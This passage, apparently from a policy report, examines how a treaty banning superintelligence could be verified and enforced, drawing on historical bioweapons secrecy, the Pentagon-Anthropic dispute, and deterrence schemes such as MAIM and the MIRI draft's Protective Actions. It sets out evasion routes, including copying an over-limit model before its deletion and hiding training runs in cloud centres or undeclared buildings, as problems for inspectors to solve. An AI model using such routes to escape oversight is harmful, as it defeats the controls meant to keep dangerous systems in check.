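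In 1973 Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making medicines and vaccines. It did make them, so its scientists could answer casual questions truthfully, but its main task was to develop weapons for the Defense Ministry. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the wider program employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Some of them adapted smallpox and plague for use in missiles. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year of war.

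Many of these people believed that the Americans were doing the same. Alibek wrote that when he joined, a security officer told him about the treaty and said the United States was lying about its compliance. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American germ weapons program. If he is right, part of the American government was undermining a promise that the rest was keeping. The belief may have been more of a justification than a cause, since the Soviet armed forces had wanted these weapons for decades. The CIA's toxin cannot have started the program either, because it was not public before 1975, but its disclosure must have made American denials harder to believe.

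In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused them of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible, and no inspector had the right to investigate the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and became the first senior insider to confirm the program abroad. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. When their experts toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts showed them scrubbed laboratories and lied about what the equipment was for.

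Alibek joined the return visit to the United States that December. He saw old germ weapons plants that had plainly stood idle for years, concluded that the American program had ended, and left for the United States in 1992. That year Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the country had violated the convention, banned the work by decree and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. It is uncertain whether the generals obeyed him. Russia never let foreign experts into its military germ laboratories, and later officials went back to denying that there had been an offensive program. The program began as a government's deception, but the military may have continued it for a time against the president's orders.

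### American biodefense at the edge of the rules

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without live germs or a fuse, to learn how well the design would spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

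The agencies could say that each project served defense. The convention allows germs for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons designed to deliver them for hostile use has no such exception. Government lawyers disagreed about the bomb. Those who approved it argued that a test model was not meant for hostile use, while others thought that a bomb was a weapon whatever its owner intended. Former Clinton officials told the newspaper that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work. The United States had left the projects out of the yearly biodefense reports that parties exchange.

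No agency had disobeyed an order, and the government had probably not meant to break the treaty. But a foreign observer who found a secret germ factory and a Soviet-style bomb could reasonably have concluded otherwise. Officials also told the *Times* that the wish to keep such projects secret was a major reason President George W. Bush had just rejected a plan for inspections under the convention. Those inspections might have shown other countries that these few small projects were legal, as the government believed.

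### How secrecy defeats an order

The four cases stayed hidden for different lengths of time, and inspectors did not uncover any of them unaided.

| Case | Time hidden | Who knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxin | 5 years | Three people in one CIA branch and some Army staff | An officer answered the director's call for past misconduct |
| South Korean enrichment | 4 years | The institute; the government's knowledge is disputed | A new duty to declare past work |
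| Soviet program | About 16 years until the first senior defector | The top leadership and many thousands of staff | Defectors, then a new president |
| American biodefense projects | Up to 4 years | The agencies; the White House only in part | Reporters |

Intelligence agencies divide their work into compartments, so that each employee knows only what the job requires. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared for the Fort Detrick project. This protects secrets, but it also keeps facts from the people who write the rules. Helms did not tell the White House study group on germ weapons that the CIA had any, and could not recall telling Nixon or Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The people drafting the order therefore did not know everything it had to cover. The only people who could interpret it precisely were those who wanted to keep the poison. Helms said later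 that, as he was neither a chemist nor a biologist, he could not have written a directive that settled Gordon's objections.

Dividing custody between organizations made the stock harder to track. The Army left it off its inventory because it belonged to the CIA, and Gordon never inventoried his own vault. CIA staff dealt with Fort Detrick under a cover name. The cans of toxin carried a warning not to use them without permission from "P600," which nobody at the CIA could identify. It was an Army account number for the CIA's money.

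Officials of the time also valued deniability, which meant arranging secret work so that the United States could plausibly disown it. Colby told the senators that deniability was meant to deceive foreign governments and had nothing to do with the agency's internal records, but he agreed that it could also leave the American government uninformed. Secrecy can also protect an agency from its own public. A Senate report in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy describes CIA drug experiments on people who did not know they were subjects. To help explain the tight secrecy, the report quotes the agency's inspector general, who worried about others learning of "unethical and illicit" work.

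No one outside the agencies was checking on them. Senator Charles Mathias recalled that some members of Congress had asked the agencies not to tell them things. The CIA's MKNAOMI program cost about $3 million over 18 years, too little to stand out in a budget.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to put orders in writing and ask for proof of compliance. The Pentagon did this thoroughly in 1970, and its lawyer could give the senators more than a dozen dated memos and inventories. The toxin still left an Army laboratory, so paperwork alone would not have been enough, but investigators could use it to see where to look.

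Legislators can oversee the agencies. A law passed in December 1974 required the president to approve each CIA covert operation abroad and report it to Congress. After the Church hearings, the Senate and the House each set up a permanent intelligence committee whose staff hold security clearances. These committees see far more than their predecessors did, but they depend mostly on what the agencies tell them. Their control of money would also be a limited check on AI, because the roughly $100 million worth of chips needed for a powerful covert training run would be about a tenth of one percent of the more than $100 billion the United States now spends on intelligence each year.

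Criminal law gives an official a personal reason to refuse to take part in a banned weapons program. When Gordon kept the toxin, he risked a reprimand or his job. Since 1990, developing or possessing germs or toxins for use as a weapon has been a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to life in prison. But such a law deters people only if their government wants to enforce it, and Soviet prosecutors were never going to charge the head of Biopreparat.

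Governments can also require officials to sign for what they hold. Under Colby, CIA employees had to sign a yearly statement of standards that told them to report questionable activities. A superintelligence ban could go further by requiring the head of every laboratory and every classified program with AI chips to certify each year, under penalty of prosecution, how many chips the unit has, what it has trained and which models it has kept. The signer would have to ask subordinates the questions that nobody asked Gordon. Without a named signer, investigators have to ask the right person the right question, which Colby said had been his main difficulty.

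Declarations work best when inspectors can check them. South Korea disclosed its nuclear experiments as it was accepting wider inspections, which would have made continued denial riskier. No inspectors check the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, and in most years since the reports began, fewer than half of the parties have submitted one.

None of this constrains a government that is determined to cheat, because it appoints the signers and the prosecutors. Other states then depend on insiders willing to talk to foreigners. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to make that easier. It protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith, as well as their relatives. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and nondisclosure agreements do not apply. The treaty's technical body must offer confidential channels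 for reports, and parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

These rules would conflict with every major power's secrecy laws. An American intelligence employee can take a concern to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress, but telling a Chinese inspector about a classified program could bring charges under the Espionage Act. The United States and China would both have to change their laws for the article to have any effect. Governments have punished people for this kind of disclosure. Russia jailed the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in the 1990s for revealing its secret nerve agents, though it later dropped the case. Mordechai Vanunu described Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986. He exposed no treaty breach, because Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome and he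 spent 18 years in prison. A state that runs a forbidden laboratory will not keep a promise to spare whoever reports it, so asylum is the most useful part of the article.

Offering asylum also gives people a reason to make false claims. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, described mobile germ laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to justify invading Iraq. Inspectors would need to check a tip against chip records or power use before any government acted on it.

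The draft's rules on research might reach insiders earlier. Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies. An auditor who works in a building every day should notice more than a visitor. The draft's interviews with researchers look less promising, because the researcher's own government may supervise them, supposedly to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. Pasechnik probably would not have described Biopreparat with a Soviet official in the room. The draft also cites a center founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying such scientists costs less than catching them, and governments could do the same for AI engineers.

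### What a superintelligence program could repeat

Gordon hid the toxin in a freezer without staff or a budget, but an official could not train a very powerful model that way. Even the modest covert program described earlier would need thousands of chips, which the agency's director or finance office would probably notice. An agency is therefore less likely to train a forbidden model behind its government's back than to keep one it was supposed to delete.

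If a ban led a government to order its agencies to delete a model trained above the legal limit, staff could reason as Gordon did that the model had cost a fortune and that nobody would be allowed to make another. Hiding it would be easier than hiding the toxin. A careful count of the Army's stock could have shown that the 11 grams Gordon took were missing, but someone who copies a model leaves the original for inspectors to watch being deleted. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes in memory, so 13 of them could run a one-terabyte model, and the draft treaties leave up to 16 unmonitored. Thirteen chips could serve only a few users at once, but an intelligence service might not need more. The best protection would be to limit who could copy the model and keep tamper-evident logs of its movements, long before any order to delete it.

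A government that wanted to cheat could hide its project inside a civilian industry, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program behind vaccine production. Commercial cloud computing would provide equally good cover, because a data center can serve ordinary customers on some chips and train a forbidden model on others. The project would also need far fewer people, perhaps a few hundred, compared with the tens of thousands who worked in the Soviet program.

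A smaller program has fewer people who might defect. If the Soviet program employed an average of 30,000 people in the 16 years before Pasechnik left, it had one senior defector in 480,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 300 staff would have one every 1,600 years on average. This comparison is too pessimistic, because most Soviet workers knew little and could not travel, whereas nearly everyone in a small AI team would understand what it was building. But even if each of the 300 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that anyone did so that year would be only 26 percent. Article X would have to make insiders much more willing to talk before a government could count on hearing from one.

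Late discovery is the larger problem. The five-year delay in finding the CIA's toxin did little harm because the toxin sat unused. A covert AI project might need only a year or so, and a defector who came forward after 16 years would be too late to stop it. Whistleblower rules would be most useful early on, while a government is gathering chips and recruiting engineers, because some of the people it approaches will refuse.

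The American biodefense projects may be the easiest for other agencies to imitate, since the agencies running them did not have to defy or deceive anyone. If a treaty exempted defensive testing, an intelligence service that suspected a rival of training a dangerous model could build a similar one, and its lawyers could defend it as the CIA's lawyers defended the copied bomb. The CIA's bomb could not have infected anybody because it contained no live germs, but an AI built to show how dangerous a rival's system might be would need the same abilities and would be as dangerous as the original.

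## When private companies build the military's AI

The CIA got its shellfish toxin from an Army laboratory, and the Soviet Union made its germ weapons in state-owned plants. By contrast, armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly get their strongest AI from private companies, which train models to sell to the public and then supply them to governments. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, private firms lead the public sector at every stage from designing chips to training the most advanced models. Google, Meta and OpenAI once forbade military use of their models but have since lifted those bans. A treaty that bound companies and exempted the state would have to separate commercial work from military work, although the two often share engineers, chips and models.

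### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Anthropic's Claude is a well-documented example because the company's March 2026 lawsuit against the Department of War put many details on record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic trains Claude as a general-purpose model in commercial data centers and sells it to businesses and individuals. American defense and intelligence agencies started using it in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. The government vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

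Anthropic's role in installing a model ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what officials ask it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them, and recording them can't block an answer.

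Any change to the model itself has to come before installation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. In classified systems, contractors connect the finished model to military data and tools. Claude sorted and analyzed intelligence in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the military, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean news report. The department cannot update the installed model like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then has to install in its place.

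A cap on training compute would reach the armed forces through their suppliers, because each better model the army receives begins as a training run at a company. The company knows exactly how large that run was, so it could provide good evidence of a forbidden one. It could provide little evidence that the army had broken a limit on use, because it knows almost nothing about how the army uses the model. The cap would be harder to check if an army held its own copy of a model and continued the training itself.

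The Pentagon also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. At 2025 prices, $200 million would buy about 6,400 H100 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months at full speed. So the Pentagon can afford the hardware for a strong model. It depends on companies because they have the engineers and the training methods. The Army has recruited some of that expertise by appointing senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit called Detachment 201.

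### The dispute over limits on use

In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company's terms for military customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Both bans were only contract terms, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

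In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. The Pentagon and Anthropic traded drafts in January and February while arguing in the press. A senior official told Axios that the department might cut ties with the company but would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the any-lawful-use term. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

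Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told the military's contractors and suppliers to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close."

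Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, the district court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it mainly argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

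The panel split two to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military networks, since both sides agree that the department may choose its own suppliers.

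By early October the department had replaced Claude with other companies' models. It had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because so many systems contained Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model." He said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster.

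Opinions differ on how much the change disrupted work. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the platform that had to switch, so he had a reason to play down the trouble. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the tools missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models themselves.

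The dispute was about use, but it shows how little a company can do to restrain a government that buys its models. A contract that allows every lawful use leaves the law as the only limit. If Congress banned superintelligence but the ban did not cover the department, a supplier could not fill the gap with its own terms. And because most large technology companies do some business with the military, a company subject to an order like Hegseth's could lose many of its private customers along with its government contracts. A company deciding whether to refuse a government request to run a forbidden training job would know this.

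### The NSA, Mythos and the June order

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, another part of the same department was reportedly adopting a stronger Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that model, Mythos, in April 2026 but kept it from wide release because of its hacking ability. It briefed senior officials before making Mythos available outside the company, later gave government partners access, and held talks with the White House about working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos at about that time. The district judge thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a security threat.

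The Mythos break-ins described by General Rudd, the NSA's director, would explain the agency's interest. But his remark, as Miotti quotes it, leaves out important conditions, such as what access the testers gave the model at the start and whether anyone was defending the networks.

According to Miotti, Mythos prompted the executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and national-security networks. It also ordered a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models." Companies may voluntarily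 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory license for developing or releasing a model.

The public had Claude before the agencies did, but under the order the government could test a covered model before anyone else outside the company. This could help a ban on superintelligence, because the NSA would gain experience in measuring dangerous abilities, which inspectors will need. But the benchmark covers only hacking, and it is secret, so a foreign government could not check the results. An intelligence service that regularly gets the first look at the strongest models would also lose something valuable if companies stopped making them.

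### China and military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a commission to oversee it in 2017. In principle, the army benefits from civilian research, and civilian firms can compete for military work. A 2017 law also obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The Belfer Center argues that fusion could help the Chinese military adopt the latest research efficiently. It also cites a 2022 rule that makes companies register certain algorithms with the government. That rule is weak evidence of fusion, because it covers systems that recommend content and can sway public opinion, and its purpose is mainly political control.

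Purchasing records give a better idea of who supplies China's military. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies, and only about 8 percent were on American export-control or sanctions lists. In 2025 the center examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and their institutes still led, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

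These studies show that the Chinese army buys widely, but they provide less evidence about the most powerful models. Much of the spending in the published records went on specialized products such as drones and image analysis software. The most sensitive contracts are secret, so they are missing from the count. The army may also need no contract. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so an army can use them without buying anything and without the company knowing. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

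Some analysts think Americans overrate fusion. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security that the policy was still mostly an aspiration. Private firms had trouble getting the licenses and clearances they needed for military work, and officials tended to favor state-owned companies. Kania and Laskai also warned against treating every Chinese company as an arm of the military. Their evidence is now several years old, and the later award notices suggest that some of those barriers have come down.

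Congress requires the Pentagon to keep a list of Chinese military companies. A company can qualify by contributing to military-civil fusion, even if it makes no weapons. The January 2025 list had 134 names. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the additions, and both denied being military companies. Since June 2026 the law has barred the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies. In 2026 the US government also penalized an American company for refusing the US military's terms.

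Neither government leaves companies much independence. China can demand help under its intelligence law, while the United States has the Defense Production Act and enormous buying power. American companies can sue the government, as Anthropic did, and sometimes win. Chinese companies are much less able to defy the security services in public. So an American negotiator would probably treat any large Chinese AI laboratory as a possible state program, whatever its contracts show. After the events of February 2026, Chinese negotiators have grounds to treat American laboratories the same way.

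### How a ban on companies would weaken armies

A ban that stopped companies from training stronger models would also keep state programs that depend on those companies from getting them. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models of similar quality ready to install. Under a ban, switching suppliers would not get it a stronger model. The models already on classified networks would keep working, but the military's AI would stay at roughly the level it was at when the ban began.

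This would affect smaller states even more. The Belfer Center explains that many cannot afford to train a leading model, partly because of export controls on chips, so they license one from a private company. If the United States and China alone stopped their companies from developing better models, most of the world's armed forces would lose their source of them, whether or not their governments had signed. France is one of the few exceptions, since its forces can buy from the French company Mistral.

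A rich state could recover by building its own laboratory, since it has the money for chips and a ban would leave engineers looking for work. The shortage would last only until the state had assembled a team and a data center. The Pentagon needed about seven months just to exchange one finished commercial model for others, so building a laboratory would surely take longer, perhaps a year or more. During that time the state would have to buy chips and hire well-known people, which other governments might notice. Armies' dependence on companies therefore helps a ban mostly in its early years, before governments have had time to replace their suppliers.

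An exemption for state programs would let companies go on training advanced models under defense contracts. The government might also use the exemption to push companies into work they would have been glad to see banned.

### Who is the developer?

Suppose a laboratory signs a classified contract to train a model for an intelligence agency. The training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the cap in MIRI's draft. The laboratory rents 20,000 H100 chips from a cloud company, which can finish the run in 29 days at full speed. The agency pays for everything and receives the finished model. If the ban exempts state programs, somebody has to decide whether this run counts as a state program.

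A purpose test like the EU's would exempt the run because the model is only for intelligence work. The parties can easily satisfy the test on paper, since they write the contract that states the purpose. The test also fails if the purpose changes after training. If the agency cancels the project and the laboratory sells the model to banks, the model loses its exemption, but the run the ban was meant to prevent has already happened. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring the laboratory to delete any exempt model that the state no longer wants.

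Under an ownership test, the developer would be whoever owns the finished model. American defense contractors usually keep title to the software they write, even when the government pays for all of it, and the government gets a broad license to use it. By default, then, the laboratory would be the developer and the ban would apply. But one clause transferring title to the agency would reverse that result without changing the training. Ownership is also a poor guide to control. While the department was using Claude Gov, Anthropic could not alter the installed copies.

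A compute test would classify a run by who owns the chips. Here the owner is a cloud company that may know nothing about the contract, so the run would count as commercial and the ban would apply. This test is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because chips have a location, a power supply and an owner. A government could still meet it by buying the chips and hiring the laboratory to operate them. The United States has long run its nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos this way, where the government owns the property and a contractor employs the staff.

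The three tests give different answers for ordinary variations on the example.

| Arrangement | Exempt by purpose? | Exempt by ownership? | Exempt by compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trains for the agency on rented chips and keeps the title | Yes | No | No |
| The same, but the title passes to the agency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory trains on the agency's chips and keeps the title | Yes | No | Yes |
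| Laboratory trains for the public and sells the agency a copy | No | No | No |
| Army laboratory trains a hospital scheduling model on its own chips | No | Yes | Yes |

If a treaty used only one of these tests, lawyers would arrange each contract to pass it. Requiring all three would be much stricter, because the state would have to own the chips and hold title to the model, and could use the model only for defense. A company's staff could still do the work, so a treaty meant to keep companies out would also have to limit who may be employed.

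MIRI's draft avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't exempt the state. Its cap applies to the training run, whoever the developer is. If the laboratory acted on the agency's instructions, the state broke its promise not to develop forbidden AI, and if the laboratory acted alone, the state failed to prevent it. Other parties could object in either case.

Who developed the system would still matter inside the country, where prosecutors would have to charge somebody. The laboratory is clearly an "entity" under the Sanders–Casar bill, and the run is five times the size at which the bill's pause on advanced AI begins. The laboratory would answer that the government had ordered the work. Prosecutors might have to reveal a classified contract to dispute this, and their superiors could prefer to drop the case.

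Inspectors could catch the run without settling any of these questions. A treaty could require the operator of every large cluster to report when each training run starts and stops and how many chips it uses, including runs for classified customers. The cloud company in the example could then report 20,000 chips training for 29 days, which is enough to establish a violation, without revealing the customer's name or the model's purpose. The law would have to override any secrecy clause in the contract. The agency's simplest way to avoid such a report would be to move the work to its own chips in an undeclared building, where no cloud company keeps the records.

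## Sabotage and force against a state that cheats

A government that hides a forbidden training run in an undeclared building may escape inspectors, but other governments might still find it through spying and stop it with a cyberattack or an airstrike. Some strategists think this threat could make a ban work even among states that do not trust one another, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start one. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a blunt version of this argument in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries in an agreement to halt AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Later writers have proposed a system of threats that needs no ban, and a treaty that gives its members a right to use force.

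### Deterrence without a ban

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described the system of threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason as follows:

1. A state learns that a rival is trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.
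2. It concludes that it is in danger either way. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else.
3. It disables the project instead of waiting. It starts with covert sabotage and moves on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and threats against other targets.
4. The rival expects all of this and does not make the attempt.

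The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither Cold War superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, not to punish an attack afterward. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that the saboteur can even stay anonymous. A state that expects its project to fail has the same reason not to start it, whoever would cause the failure.

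Under MAIM, a state may build any AI that its rivals will tolerate. It breaks no promise by going further, so MAIM is not a ban. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threats would deter states for some years, until they could agree on proper verification.

Mutual threats of sabotage require each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such threats as a possible default and notes that states could improve both abilities if they wanted a more stable balance. MAIM's supporters also want governments to discuss which projects would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals verify what happens inside. They warn against hardening projects so heavily that rivals take alarm, which means a state would reassure its rivals partly by leaving its most valuable laboratories vulnerable to sabotage.

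### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for the use of force. Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working toward superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the draft's main rules. The target may be another party or a state outside the agreement, including one that has left.

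The draft calls force a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use its armed forces to disable AI hardware and the facilities that support it.

An action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must minimize harm to civilians where practical. It may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for overthrowing a government. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, although it may delay publication for security reasons. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended or the other side verifiably gives up its chips. The other parties agree not to treat a proper action as aggression or retaliate against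 it.

Most arms control treaties leave threats of sabotage or force unspoken. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they want to deter leaders who wrongly believe that a reckless superintelligence project would benefit them. They also hope that written limits would make abuse harder.

The procedure is the weakest part. MIRI's draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. In MIRI's version, an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China, as its first members, could each refuse an inspection of their own suspected sites. A Protective Action doesn't need the council's permission, so the accused government could block an inspection but not the use of force against it.

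The council reviews each action afterward. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. If the council decides these cases by consensus too, Washington and Beijing could each veto a finding against itself. A small country that bombed a neighbor, or was bombed by one, would have no such veto.

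### Pretexts and the law of self-defense

A state that attacks under Article XII decides for itself what the evidence shows, so it could misread or misrepresent it. The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied on false reports of germ laboratories, and it came after a decade of inspections had produced far more information than anyone has about a secret AI project. Article XII's ban on pretexts would not have prevented that invasion, because American leaders presented it as disarmament.

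The draft bases the right to use force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and a training run is not an armed attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes preemptive force, used against an attack that is about to come, from preventive force, used against a danger that may develop later. He writes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Striking a half-built model looks much more like prevention. Parties could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but a state that never signed has not consented, and the Charter takes priority over any other treaty.

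Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so disrupting it counts as defense. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Unless norms had already changed, a government that struck would face much the same condemnation as any other attacker.

### Would anyone see the program in time?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the fullest account of what spies might miss. The commentary appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. It argues that chips and data centers are easy to watch but are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although American intelligence had watched Chinese AI for years. Spying can also look like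 theft, since an agent who learns how far a rival has come may learn how to catch up.

Attacking an innocent site by mistake could start a war. Suppose intelligence services watch 20 suspicious sites, and only one hides a forbidden training run. If they recognize a real violation nine times in ten and mistake an innocent site for a violation one time in ten, they will flag about three sites on average, about two of them innocent. Each side also knows that the other might strike by mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

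Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM. They also reject the idea that a project could finish before anyone reacted, because most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Their first point is fair, but it does not make the intelligence any better. Their second depends on forecasts that nobody can test.

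A ban would help by giving spies something simpler to look for. The draft also gives an accused party only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and requires it to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call. If the council caused no delay, the process from complaint to inspection would take about six days. The covert cluster of 3,200 chips described earlier would need a year for its training run, so six days would be quick enough if somebody noticed the building early. The timetable suits large clusters less well, because ten thousand H100s at full speed would perform five times the compute cap in six days.

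### Where to draw the line

A state that makes a threat also has to make clear what would trigger it. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and argues that MAIM fails several. The line that Hendrycks has suggested, thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, comes so late that a state could build a decisive weapon soon after crossing it. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of them serious enough to start a war over. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than the developers. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because threats are supposed to win states access to their rivals' laboratories, but a state without that access cannot tell when to carry out its threat.

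Hendrycks and Khoja think the demand for precision is excessive. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. They argue that vague warnings can work if governments keep talking about what they mean.

The comparison holds only in part, because an attack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone and an improvement in AI research is not. Abecassis recommends moving the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which is close to what the MIRI draft does. The table applies his conditions to MAIM and to a ban whose members can use force.

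| Condition for deterrence | MAIM | A ban with a compute cap, backed by force |
|---|---|---|
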